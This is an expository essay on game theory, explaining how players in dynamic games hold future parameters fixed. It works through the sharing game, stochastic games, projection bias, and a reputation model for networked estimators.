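# Holding Future Parameters Fixed in Games That Change Over Time

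## What players must forecast when the game itself changes

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own, as when two firms set prices or two boats fish the same bay. Many games go on for years, and their terms change along the way as the fish stock falls, a rival's costs drop, or a new firm enters. A fully rational player would have to forecast these changes and how the other players will respond to them. Economists, biologists and computer scientists who model such games often assume instead that each player supposes present values will last, picks the action that is best on that supposition, and revises when the values change. This can be called the fixed-parameter assumption, and modellers usually defend it by appeal to bounded rationality, the idea that real decision-makers have limited time, information and ability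 to calculate.

Judging the shortcut requires understanding the problem it replaces, which a game with two players and two actions is enough to show.

### The sharing game

Two players decide, each without seeing the other's choice, whether to share something with the other. Sharing costs the sharer c and gives the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Refusing costs nothing and gives nothing. Biologists, who use this game to study how cooperation evolves, call it the donation game; a plainer name is the sharing game. With b = 2 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are:

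| | Other shares | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | b − c = 1 | −c = −1 |
| **Refuse** | b = 2 | 0 |

Each player gets exactly c more by refusing than by sharing, whatever the other player does. But both do better when both share (1 each) than when both refuse (0 each). A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma.

A player's *best response* is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else. In the sharing game, refusing is the best response whether the other player shares or refuses, so mutual refusal is the only Nash equilibrium if the two play only once, as Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022) note in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*.

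Things are different if the same two players meet repeatedly. In a *repeated game*, players face the same game, called the *stage game*, in every period. They use a *discount factor*, written δ, to compare a gain today with a loss later. It is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. The payoff in the period after that gets weight δ², and so on. A steady payoff of x per period is then worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ). We can also interpret δ as the chance that there will be a next period.

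Suppose both players adopt the following rule: share as long as both have always shared, and after any refusal, refuse forever. Game theorists call it the grim trigger. A player who keeps to it while the other does too collects b − c in every period. A player who refuses today collects b today, because the other is still sharing, and then nothing ever again. Sharing is a best response when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

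Multiplying out gives b − c ≥ b − δb, and so

δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 2 and c = 1, sharing can be sustained only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, sharing forever is worth 10 and refusing is worth 2. At δ = 0.4, sharing is worth only about 1.67, so players refuse. The threat to refuse forever is credible because once the other player has begun to do so, a player who shares loses c and gets nothing back, which makes refusing a best response.

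Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the same condition in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, but with a strict inequality, δ > c/b. They ask when learning programs that adjust to their own past payoffs will settle into sharing and stay there. A player at exactly δ = c/b is indifferent, so it has no incentive to keep sharing.

The threshold depends heavily on what the other player would do after a refusal. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a more forgiving rule than the grim trigger, each player shares if both did the same thing last period and refuses otherwise. After a single refusal, both players refuse for one period and then share again. Refusing therefore saves c today and loses only b − c tomorrow, so sharing is worthwhile only if δ(b − c) ≥ c. With b = 2 and c = 1, no δ below 1 satisfies this condition. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.25, compared with 0.2 for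 the grim trigger.

The punishment lasts one period only if the player who refused also refuses the next time. If it tries to make amends by sharing while the other is refusing, the two have again done different things, so the other refuses once more. The loss from refusing today therefore depends on what the player does next period, so a player has to forecast its own behavior even in a game that never changes.

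The player does not have to forecast the stage game here, because b and c are the same in every period. That is also why the value of the whole future reduces to x/(1 − δ).

### Letting the benefit move

Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) point out in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* that ordinary models of repeated games assume a constant environment, in which what people do in one round has no effect on the game they face in the next. That assumption is plainly wrong for a fishery or an epidemic.

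Geng and colleagues analyse about the smallest departure from it. Sharing always costs c, but the benefit is b₁ in a rich state and b₂ in a poor state, with b₁ larger than b₂. A *state* is the set of facts that affect payoffs at a given date, which here is only whether the period is rich or poor. The next period is rich if both players share and poor otherwise. Players see the current state and choose accordingly.

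Suppose both players share when the state is rich and refuse when it is poor. A player who refuses in the rich state gets b₁ at once, but the state then stays poor forever because nobody shares in it. The comparison is the same as for the grim trigger, so sharing is sustained when δ ≥ c/b₁. Now suppose both players share in both states. A player who refuses saves c today and makes tomorrow's state poor, but both share tomorrow and the state is rich again the day after. The player loses only b₁ − b₂, one period later, so the condition becomes δ(b₁ − b₂) ≥ c, or δ ≥ c/(b₁ − b₂).

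In their simulations, Geng and colleagues set b₁ = 5, b₂ = 2 and c = 1, so the poor state is the game in the payoff table above. The thresholds are then 0.2 for the first pattern and about 0.33 for the second. Refusing in both states is an equilibrium at any δ, because sharing with someone who always refuses neither earns anything nor improves the state. The remaining pattern, refusing when rich and sharing when poor, is never an equilibrium. The last two columns of the table below give the discounted value of being in each state when δ = 0.5.

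| What both players do | Smallest δ | Worth of the rich state | Worth of the poor state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in both states | 0.33 | 8 | 5 |
| Share when rich, refuse when poor | 0.2 | 8 | 0 |
| Refuse in both states | any | 0 | 0 |

This is a simple case of a *stochastic game*, which Shapley (1953) introduced in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in a retrospective also called *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. In the version that Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2013) use in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, it consists of a list of states, a stage game for each state, and a rule of motion that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for every state and combination of actions. A stochastic game with one state is a repeated game, and one with a single player is a planning problem called a Markov decision process. The next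 state need not depend on the players' actions. In the laboratory game of *Strategic complexity and cognitive skills affect brain response in interactive decision-making*, the stage game switched at random between a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game whatever the subjects did.

Small details of how the game moves between states matter a good deal. Kleshnina and colleagues simulated populations whose members tend to copy better-paid strategies. Sharing had a cost of 1 and gave a benefit of 1.8 in the good state and 1.3 in the poor one. In one game, any refusal to share led to the poor state, which lasted one period whatever the players did. Players who could see the state learned to share consistently, while those who could not mostly refused. The researchers then changed one transition so that the poor state ended only if at least one player shared in it. Both populations then mostly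 shared, and the one that could not see the state shared more.

### Equilibrium when strategies follow the state

A strategy in a stochastic game could depend on the whole history of play, but the usual practice is to consider only strategies that depend on nothing but the current state. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, each player uses such a strategy, and it is a best response from every state, including states that play would never reach. Maskin and Tirole (2001) define the concept generally in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* and give practical and philosophical reasons for using it. In practice, it often cuts a large number of equilibria down to a few. Philosophically, they argue, state-dependent strategies are the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality and respect the maxim that bygones are bygones.

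Teaching notes from MIT contain the blunter remark that the restriction essentially eliminates the effect of punishments. The unchanging sharing game is an example. It has only one state, so a state-dependent strategy must be "always share" or "always refuse", and only the second is a best response to itself. Grim trigger is excluded because who refused last year doesn't affect this year's payoffs. Punishment is possible again in the two-state game. "Share when rich, refuse when poor" is a valid Markov strategy there because a past refusal has changed b itself.

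Ariel Rubinstein, a game theorist whom Maskin and Tirole quote, objected to strategies that ignore history. Suppose a model assumes that a bargainer always demands half, but she has demanded more than half seventeen times in a row. Her opponent, following the model, still expects her to demand half next time. Rubinstein thought this left out much of what dynamic games are meant to capture, which is how beliefs change with experience. Maskin and Tirole reply that he is describing a game in which players are unsure of each other's preferences, and that players do update their beliefs in the version of their concept for such games. That seems right as a defence of the definition, but it also means that players must forecast the other player's type.

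### Forecasts that depend on one another

To decide whether to share today, a player in the two-state game needs to know the future states, the other player's future actions, and its own future actions, which matter for the reason illustrated by win-stay, lose-shift. It also needs to know how the state and the other player's actions will differ depending on what it does now, because that difference is the entire benefit of sharing.

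For one player taken alone this is manageable. Suppose the other player follows a known state-dependent strategy σ, so that σ(s) is its action in state s. Neyman explains in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that the first player then faces an ordinary one-person planning problem. Write V(s) for the most that it can get, in discounted total, starting from state s. Then

V(s) = max over a of [ u(s, a, σ(s)) + δ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, σ(s)) · V(s′) ].

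Here u is the payoff in the current period, P gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and the sum is over those states. For any δ below 1, exactly one V satisfies the equation, and that V determines the best action in each state. V contains the player's forecast of its own conduct, P is its forecast of the state, and σ is its forecast of the other player.

σ is hard to forecast because the other player is solving the same equation, with the first player's strategy in place of σ. Suppose δ = 0.5 and the state is poor. If the other player will share there, the first should too, because sharing lowers a player's payoff by 1 now but raises tomorrow's benefit from 2 to 5, a gain worth 1.5 today. If the other will refuse, the first should also refuse, because the state stays poor either way. The other player's decision depends on the first's in the same way. Neither can settle the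 matter by first working out the value of the poor state, because that value is 5 if both share in it and 0 if neither does.

Expecting the other player to share more often can also make refusing the better choice. At δ = 0.25, a player in the rich state who expects the other to refuse whenever the state is poor does best to share, with a payoff of 5.33 against 5. If the player expects the other to share in every state, it does best to refuse forever, with a payoff of 5.67 against 5.33. A wrong forecast of what the other would do in a state that has not yet arisen can therefore reverse the best action now.

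The economist Oskar Morgenstern described this kind of regress in 1935 as an "endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions." *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, quotes the passage at length. He thought that only an arbitrary decision, not knowledge, could break the chain, and that the others would have to foresee that decision too. He concluded that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium were irreconcilable.

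Later theory shows that he overstated this. Shapley proved that equilibrium strategies depending only on the state exist when two players have exactly opposed interests, and A. M. Fink extended the result to any number of players and any payoffs, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. Mutually consistent forecasts therefore exist, but players may not be able to find them or agree on them. At δ = 0.5 all three patterns in the table are Markov perfect equilibria under the same payoffs, rule of motion and patience, and a player cannot tell from the definition which one the other has in mind. Forecasting also gets harder as the number of players grows. In many economic models each player has its own state, such as a firm's capacity, and in a Markov perfect equilibrium, as Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub describe it, each player's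 strategy depends on the current states of all players.

The fixed-parameter assumption is roughly the kind of resolution Morgenstern had in mind, except that nobody has to foresee it. The player assumes that today's benefit and the other player's present behaviour will last. The player can then use the observed current values of σ and the state, instead of working out σ and the state's path from the other player's reasoning.

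## What exactly is held fixed

A player who expects the other's behaviour to last could expect the other to repeat this period's action or to keep following the rule that led to it. In the sharing game these two expectations can lead to opposite choices, so the assumption needs to be stated exactly.

### The definition

Let θₜ stand for the quantities at date t that affect payoffs and that the player cannot forecast, such as the benefit and the cost of sharing. Let aₜ be the player's own action, oₜ the other player's action, and u(aₜ, oₜ, θₜ) the player's payoff in that period. A *foresighted player*, one who forecasts correctly how the game and the other players will change, chooses its actions at date i to maximise

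Σ δᵗ⁻ⁱ · u(aₜ, oₜ, θₜ), summed over t = i, i + 1, i + 2, …

Under the fixed-parameter assumption, the player maximises

Σ δᵗ⁻ⁱ · u(aₜ, oₜ, θᵢ)

over the same dates. Only the subscript on θ is different. The player still counts every future period and still discounts, but it uses today's parameters throughout. It carries out the first step of its plan, and at date i + 1 it solves the problem again with θᵢ₊₁. Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed (2014), in *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents*, state the assumption in nearly this form, and add that the true values go on changing while the player calculates as if they did not.

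Suppose sharing costs 1, δ is 0.5, and the benefit θ will be 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in successive periods. If both players share for as long as the benefit exceeds the cost, the stream is worth 4 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.125, or about 6.1. A player who assumes that the benefit will stay at 5 values it at 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8. Its estimates in the next three periods are 6, 4 and 2, all too high, because the player updates θ each period but still assumes that the new value will last.

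A player who holds θ fixed need not be naive. Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) describes investors as following a convention that "the existing state of affairs will continue indefinitely" unless they have specific reasons to expect a change, even though they know from experience that it almost certainly will not. The definition should include the same exception. If the government has already announced a tax rise for next year, the player can forecast it, so the tax rate is not part of θ.

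### Five things a player can hold fixed

The formula fixes θ but lets the actions vary. Modellers often fix more than θ, and what they fix can matter more than the error in θ. In one example, the benefit is 5, the cost is 1, δ = 0.5, and both players have shared so far.

If the player holds only the payoffs fixed, it faces an ordinary repeated game with b = 5. The other player's future actions still depend on what the player does, so threats and rewards work as usual. Against a grim trigger player, sharing is worth 8 and refusing is worth 5. If the benefit later drops to 1.5, the player faces a different repeated game, where the threshold c/b is 0.67, and it stops sharing.

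Now suppose the player also holds the other's *actions* fixed, so that oₜ = oᵢ at every later date. The player can then vary only its own action in each term of the sum, so the same action is best in every period. The player repeats its *myopic best response*, the action that is best against what the other is doing now. In the sharing game, that action is refusing. If the other is sharing, refusing forever is worth 10 and sharing forever is worth 8. If the other is refusing, refusing is worth 0 and sharing is worth −2. Patience makes no difference, because the factor 1/(1 − δ) multiplies both options. Cournot's adjustment process, in which each firm responds to its rival's last output, works this way.

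Authors do not always make clear which of these they mean. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) assume that players believe their environment is stationary and do not try to influence one another's future play. Their "environment" includes the other players, whereas holding the environment fixed in the narrower sense means fixing only payoffs, states and who meets whom.

A player can also hold the other's *rule* fixed, and expect the other to keep responding to events as it has so far. What this implies depends on the rule:

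| The player expects the other, who now shares, to | Sharing from now on | Refusing from now on |
|---|---|---|
| share whatever happens | 8 | 10 |
| refuse forever after any refusal | 8 | 5 |
| refuse only after two refusals in a row | 8 | 7.5 |

This is not irrational in itself, since every player in a Nash equilibrium takes the others' strategies as given. It becomes a problem when the player has misread the other's rule, or when the other is revising it.

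The table also holds the player's own plan fixed, since it compares only sharing forever with refusing forever. This makes no difference in the top row, where the best plan is constant. But against someone who tolerates single refusals, a player who considers only constant plans would miss the option of refusing every other period, which is never punished and is worth about 9.3.

The remaining item is the *matching* of players. Suppose that partners stay together each period with probability 0.3 and otherwise part for good, and that new partners know nothing of the past. A player can then be punished for refusing only while the pair lasts, so the condition for sharing with a grim trigger player becomes 0.3 × δ ≥ c/b. Here 0.15 is less than 0.2, so the player should refuse. A player who assumes it will always meet the same partner compares 0.5 with 0.2 and shares. Unlike fixing the other player's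 actions, which makes sharing look worthless, fixing the matching makes it look better than it is.

These choices also interact. Suppose both players in the two-state game of Geng and colleagues share when the state is rich and refuse when it is poor. A player who holds the state fixed at rich does not see that refusing would make it poor. It expects the other to keep sharing, values refusal at 10 and sharing at 8, and so refuses. The claim that threats survive when only the environment is fixed therefore holds for threats that depend on past actions, but not for threats that depend only on the state, as in a Markov perfect equilibrium, because fixing the state then fixes the other player's actions as well.

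### Ideas that resemble it

In the sharing game, δ drops out when the player holds everything fixed, so the player behaves just like someone with δ = 0, who cares only about today. The two behave differently when deciding whether to buy an investment. Suppose a permanent fishing licence will earn 5 this year, 4 next year, and so on down to nothing, and δ is 0.5. The licence is worth about 8.1 to a foresighted buyer, 10 to a buyer who assumes that earnings will stay at 5, and 5 to a buyer who ignores the future. At a price of 7, only the buyer who ignores the future declines, while at 9 only the buyer who assumes constant earnings accepts.

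Economists use *static expectations* to mean forecasting that a variable will equal its latest value. The fixed-parameter assumption goes further, because a player with static expectations can still know that the forecast may be wrong. Suppose the licence costs 9 and earns 5 this year, and that from next year it will earn either 8 or 2 forever, with equal chances. The average forecast is still 5. Buying now has an expected profit of 1, while waiting a year and buying only if earnings rise to 8 has an expected profit of 0.5 × 0.5 × (16 − 9) = 1.75. A player who treats 5 as certain sees no reason to wait and buys at once. Macroeconomists use the term "anticipated utility" for optimising as though current estimates were certain and permanent, then updating the estimates.

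The constant value need not be the latest one either. In *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (Islah and Light, 2025), people forecast interest rates and similar variables for a set number of periods and assume these stay constant afterwards, possibly at an average of past rates. This model combines the fixed-parameter assumption with a short planning horizon, which is a different limitation. Someone with a short horizon ignores distant periods or assigns them a preset value, while a fixed-parameter player includes them all but forecasts them badly.

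In a *stationary equilibrium*, individual firms may grow, shrink and close, but the overall distribution of firms stays the same, so a firm that expects today's market conditions to continue is right. A fixed-parameter player wrongly expects the same in a changing game.

### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people exaggerate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. Suppose a person is now in state s′, say hungry, and is predicting how much she will enjoy consuming x in a future state s. Her predicted utility is

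(1 − α) · u(x, s) + α · u(x, s′),

where u is her true utility and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 she predicts correctly. At α = 1 she expects her tastes not to change at all, which is the fixed-parameter assumption applied to herself.

The evidence suggests something in between. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen that Loewenstein and colleagues discuss, office workers chose snacks to receive a week later. Of those who were hungry and expected to be hungry when the snack came, 78 per cent chose an unhealthy one. Of those who had just eaten and expected to have just eaten then, 26 per cent did. If these figures show people's true tastes in each state, 26 per cent of the hungry workers who expected to be full should also have chosen an unhealthy snack. In fact 42 per cent did, so they allowed for about 70 per cent of the change in their tastes. Of the full workers who expected to be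 hungry, 56 per cent chose an unhealthy snack, so they allowed for a little under 60 per cent of the change. People have long experience of becoming hungry and full, so experience evidently does not remove the error.

Projection bias differs from the fixed-parameter assumption both in what the person gets wrong and in how much. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people foresee the future state correctly but misjudge how it will feel. They remark that it would make little difference to assume instead that people underestimate how far the state will move. That seems right for someone deciding alone, but in a game the difference would matter, because a player who foresees the state can also foresee what others will do in it.

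*Procedurally Justifiable Strategies* (Kemper and Wichardt, 2021) extends the bias to games with several stages. Players know all the monetary payoffs but misjudge the psychological ones, such as the embarrassment of refusing a child sweets in a crowded shop. They forecast their later feelings as a weighted average of the true later feelings and their present ones, and the weight on the true feelings shrinks with every move in between. If that weight is 0.8 for one move ahead, it is about 0.51 for three. Because players' expectations can conflict with what they do, an equilibrium may not exist.

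One result about projection bias should carry over to the fixed-parameter assumption. Loewenstein and colleagues consider a durable good whose value to its owner varies from day to day. People overvalue it on good days and undervalue it on bad ones, so a single decision about whether to buy is as likely to go wrong in one direction as the other. But if they have many chances to buy, and selling is harder than buying, they buy too much on average, because one good day is enough to lead to a purchase. Similarly, a player who treats a temporarily high benefit as permanent will tend to make too many hard-to-reverse commitments when there are repeated chances to make them.

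### Level or growth

The definition also doesn't specify which quantity is held fixed, and this gap is harder to close. Suppose a disease causes 100, 200 and 400 new cases in three successive weeks, and three forecasters all expect present conditions to continue. One holds the number of new cases fixed and predicts 400 for next week. Another holds the weekly increase fixed and predicts 600. The third holds the growth rate fixed and predicts 800.

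The forecaster also cannot avoid the choice by holding everything fixed at once. Cases can stay at 400 only if the growth factor falls from 2 to 1. An instruction to keep every parameter at its current value is therefore contradictory if the parameters include both the level and the growth rate. The assumption is not defined until someone lists the parameters in θ.

What players hold fixed can change what they do. Suppose the benefit of sharing has fallen from 8 to 4 to 2 over three periods, with a cost of 1 and δ = 0.6. A player who holds the benefit fixed at 2 shares with a grim trigger player, because δ is greater than c/b = 0.5. A player who holds the rate of decline fixed expects a benefit of 1 next period and less after that. This player expects to gain nothing from future cooperation, so they refuse to share today, and would do so at any δ below 1.

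People's forecasts of growth depend on how it is presented to them. In an experiment reported in *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group was told that an epidemic was growing by 26 per cent a day, and another that it was doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. Their median forecasts were 15,000 and 256,000 cases respectively, while the right answer for both was about a million. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, a study of the early coronavirus outbreak, participants guessed the case totals for the previous five days, and on average their guesses rose in nearly a straight line. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) found in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* that forecasts were much more accurate when people saw the data on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant rate appears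 as a straight line. One explanation is that people extend whatever looks like a straight line, which depends on the scale.

### What could justify one description

Philosophers have met this problem in another form. Researchers who wrote logical descriptions of actions for early AI systems needed a rule, which they called the common sense law of inertia, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that an action changes them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, Jerry Fodor objected that the law depends on which properties one counts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. Nelson Goodman had made a similar point about induction with the word "grue", which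 applies to green things before some date and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the evidence equally supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue".

Excluding odd properties, such as being a fridgeon, isn't enough to decide whether to hold fixed the level or the growth rate of an epidemic, because both are natural quantities. How the disease spreads gives a better reason for choosing between them. Infected people infect others, so if nothing about the disease or people's contacts changes, 400 cases lead to 800, and they stay at 400 only if something slows the spread. On this view, a forecaster should hold fixed the quantities that drive the process and let the others change as a result.

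This is the most convincing answer available, but the growth rate has causes of its own. In a village of 1,000 people where nobody catches the disease twice, 700 have already had it after three weeks, so there cannot be 800 new cases in the fourth. The forecaster should have held the rate of contact fixed and let the growth rate fall as fewer people remained to infect. But contact also changes, because people stay at home when they hear about the epidemic. Holding a deeper cause fixed requires more knowledge of the process, and the player made the assumption because they lacked that knowledge.

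Past accuracy might seem a simpler guide. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) collected real-time forecasts over ten weeks in late 2020 and compared them with simple baselines. One baseline repeated the last week's count and another continued the recent growth in counts. The table gives the average errors in weekly counts.

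| | Level fixed, 1 week ahead | Growth fixed, 1 week ahead | Level fixed, 2 weeks ahead | Growth fixed, 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 18,475 | 12,016 | 32,690 | 36,498 |
| Cases, Poland | 28,164 | 18,311 | 52,890 | 55,060 |
| Deaths, Germany | 479 | 202 | 835 | 383 |
| Deaths, Poland | 437 | 408 | 834 | 996 |

Holding growth fixed did better for every series one week ahead. Two weeks ahead it did worse for all but German deaths, which rose fairly steadily. German cases levelled off in November, probably because of a partial lockdown and new testing rules, so holding growth fixed overshot, as did many of the more elaborate models. Ten weeks in two countries is a small sample, but it suggests that the better description depends on how far ahead one looks. The choice also affects how good other forecasts appear. According to *Mind the Baseline*, the share of influenza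 models that beat the baseline ranged from 10 to 93 per cent, depending on which baseline the evaluators chose.

Learning from data has a deeper limit, which Esponda and Pouzo's work makes precise. Their players settle on the belief that best fits what they observe, but only among the descriptions they were willing to consider at the outset. In one of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student after one performance and then watches the next. The two performances are independent, but the instructor believes that the student's level carries over from one to the next, apart from chance and the effect of the comment. Suppose the instructor criticises performances below average and praises those above. The expected next performance is average either way, so it will typically be better than the first after criticism and worse after praise, by about 0.8 standard deviations on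 average. More data will only strengthen the instructor's conviction that criticism helps and praise harms, because the instructor mistakenly holds the student's level fixed and never considers a description that doesn't.

In a game, the players also need to use the same description. Yu and colleagues assume that all players make the fixed-parameter assumption, all know this, all know that they all know it, and so on. Keynes likewise thought that his convention could keep markets fairly stable as long as investors could rely on others to maintain it. Suppose again that the benefit has gone 8, 4, 2, and that one player holds its level fixed while the other holds its rate of decline fixed. The first player shares, the second refuses, and the first loses 1. The first player's forecast of the benefit is reasonable, but that player is wrong about which game the other thinks they are playing.

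## A worked case: sharing estimates in a network

The information-sharing model of Yu and colleagues is a version of the sharing game in which the benefit of sharing shrinks as play goes on. The paper states the fixed-parameter assumption as "Assumption 1 (Bounded rationality)", which makes it fairly easy to trace what depends on it. The main result is that even very patient agents refuse to share. This result depends less on the fixed-benefit assumption than on a restriction on what agents remember.

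### The game

In a network of devices, all estimate the same list of numbers, such as radio receivers working out which frequencies are in use. In each period every device, or agent, takes one noisy measurement and adjusts its estimate slightly to fit that measurement better. The network then randomly pairs each agent with a neighbour or leaves it unpaired. The two agents in a pair simultaneously decide whether to send each other their estimates. An agent that receives an estimate takes a weighted average of it and its own; otherwise it keeps its own. Sending an estimate costs c, whether or not the agent receives one in return.

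Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose both agents have an expected squared error of 0.8 and weight the two estimates equally. The average then has an expected squared error of (0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.4, so the partner's sharing is worth b = 0.4. With c = 0.1, one agent's expected cost for the period is:

| | Partner shares | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 0.5 | 0.9 |
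| **Refuse** | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The entries are costs, so lower is better. The table omits measurement noise, which adds the same amount to every cell. The game is again a prisoner's dilemma, with b/c = 4. But the agents' errors shrink as they keep learning. Once both errors have fallen to 0.1, a partner's estimate is worth only 0.05, less than the cost of sending it, so both agents are better off if neither shares. An ideal rule would therefore have agents share early and stop later.

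### From an endless sum to one period

At date i, an agent wants to minimise its expected discounted cost,

Σ δᵗ⁻ⁱ · E[ eₜ(oₜ) + c·aₜ ], summed over t = i, i + 1, i + 2, …

Here aₜ is 1 if the agent shares at date t and 0 if it refuses, oₜ is the partner's choice coded the same way, and eₜ(oₜ) is the agent's squared error after the exchange. E is the average over everything random. The discount factor δ accounts for both patience and the chance that agents leave the network.

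In three steps, Yu and colleagues remove the need to forecast the agent's estimates, its partners and their decisions.

Under Assumption 1, the agent supposes that its own estimate will stay the same and that it will keep meeting the same partner. The function eₜ is then the same at every date.

Next, they assume that an agent knows its current estimate but has no record of what it or its partner did before. With the same estimate, the same partner and no records, it expects to face the same problem, and so make the same choice, in every period. This gives aₜ = aᵢ for all later dates.

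Finally, the agent knows that its partner reasons in the same way, because Yu and colleagues take the assumption to be common knowledge (a lot to ask of agents with limited powers of forecasting). So the partner's choice is constant too, and oₜ = oᵢ. Every term in the sum is now the same except for its discount weight, and the sum becomes

[ e(oᵢ) + c·aᵢ ] / (1 − δ).

The divisor is the same for every option, as in the earlier case of a player who holds the other's actions fixed, so the discount factor drops out and the agent minimises its cost for a single period. Refusing saves c whatever the partner does, so it is the *dominant* strategy. With δ = 0.99, two agents who both refuse each expect a total cost of 80, compared with 50 if both shared.

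### Where the refusal comes from

Holding the benefit fixed does not by itself cause this. A player who holds only the payoffs fixed still responds to threats, as the earlier grim trigger example showed, and so do the agents here if they keep Assumption 1 but can remember. At δ = 0.99, an agent facing a grim trigger partner expects a total cost of 50 if it always shares and 79.6 if it refuses. So it shares, although it still wrongly believes that the benefit will last.

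The refusal comes from the last step, oₜ = oᵢ. When the agent weighs sharing against refusing, it assumes the partner's future behaviour will be the same either way. This is reasonable because a partner with no records has nothing to respond to. Yu and colleagues trace the inefficiency to agents' failure to use past data to predict what others will do.

Fixing the agents' estimates does matter. In the two-state game of Geng and colleagues, players with no memory could still sustain sharing because a refusal made the next state worse. Something similar might work here, since sending a good estimate improves the partner's estimate. An agent that shared only when its own estimate was good would in effect reward those who had helped it. Assumption 1 rules this out by fixing the estimates, and because the records are also missing, an agent's choice today cannot affect its partner's choice tomorrow.

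An earlier version of the model reached the same table more directly. Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed (2013), in *Reputation Design for Adaptive Networks with Selfish Agents*, reasoned that an agent has no prediction of its partner's future actions and so can only minimise its current cost, and they treated the interaction as a series of one-shot games. In that version, "bounded rational" meant that an agent follows a preset rule, like a machine. The paper substituted current values for future ones only later in the argument, as a "useful approximation" to estimation errors that random pairing makes hard to forecast. The 2015 version presented the same substitution as a limit on what agents can foresee. The equations had hardly changed, so bounded rationality looks more like a later interpretation of a convenient step than the reason for taking it.

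### What bounded rationality meant for file-sharing peers

One work that Yu and colleagues cite for their assumption is about computers, called peers, that exchange files directly and each decide how much to upload to the others. Park and van der Schaar (2009), in *On the Impact of Bounded Rationality in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, consider peers that plan ahead but have only a limited ability to model other peers' strategies. A related paper, *A framework for foresighted resource reciprocation in P2P networks* (2009), gives examples of these limits, such as a short memory of past exchanges and few categories for describing the situation. In *Evolution of resource reciprocation strategies in P2P networks*, Park and van der Schaar (2010) ask how many categories a peer should use when its computing time is limited. With more categories, a peer can describe the others better but takes longer to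 compute its best strategy.

In all this work, a peer has a crude model of how others respond to it. In Yu and colleagues' model, agents without records have none, which is a much stronger restriction and has the opposite effect on cooperation.

*Reinforcement Learning in BitTorrent Systems* (Izhak-Ratzin, Park and van der Schaar, 2010) builds a crude response model into a client for BitTorrent, a popular file-sharing system. Every ten seconds, a standard client chooses to upload to the peers currently sending it data fastest. The paper's client instead records one bit for each peer, showing whether that peer is uploading to it above a threshold speed. It counts how often each pattern of bits has followed each of its own choices, treats the frequencies as probabilities, and picks the choice with the highest expected discounted downloads. Because other peers change their behaviour, the client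 keeps updating the counts and recomputing its choices.

This is still a form of the fixed-parameter assumption, but the client holds the others' *rule* of response fixed. In tests on PlanetLab, a research network of computers, high-capacity peers finished downloads up to 33 per cent faster than with ordinary BitTorrent, and peers uploaded 64 per cent less to free-riders. The ordinary client also rewards peers who upload, so the comparison doesn't show how much a client gains from expecting a response rather than none.

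### Adding a reputation score

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to give agents a summary of the past. Each agent keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every neighbour. (This section writes the score as θ, as they do; it is unrelated to the θ that stood for unforecast parameters.) When the two meet, the score moves towards 1 if the neighbour shares and towards 0 if it refuses:

new θ = r·θ + (1 − r)·o

The number r, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the score changes. With r = 0.95, one refusal lowers a perfect score to 0.95, and 45 refusals in a row lower it to 0.1. Yu and colleagues don't let the score fall below a small positive floor, because an agent with a score of zero could never persuade anyone to share with it again.

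An agent then estimates the chance that its partner will share as θ·s, where θ is the score it gives the partner and s is the score the partner gives it. It can work out s from its own past actions if both use the same r. The agent also assumes that θ will stay at its current value, but it accounts for changes in s, which goes up when it shares and down when it refuses. This is the only effect of its actions on the partner's future behavior that it considers.

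Suppose the agent compares sharing at every date with refusing at every date. After n periods, s will be higher by 1 − rⁿ if it has shared, and so the partner's chance of sharing will be higher by θ(1 − rⁿ). Sharing forever costs c/(1 − δ), and the extra sharing by the partner is worth

θb · Σ δⁿ(1 − rⁿ) = θb · δ(1 − r) / [(1 − δ)(1 − δr)], summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

The factor 1 − δ cancels from the two sides, leaving the rule that the agent should share when

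b/c > χ/θ, where χ = (1 − δr) / [δ(1 − r)].

This time the result depends on the discount factor. The table gives the smallest benefit-to-cost ratio at which an agent will share.

| | θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.99, r = 0.95 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 12.0 |
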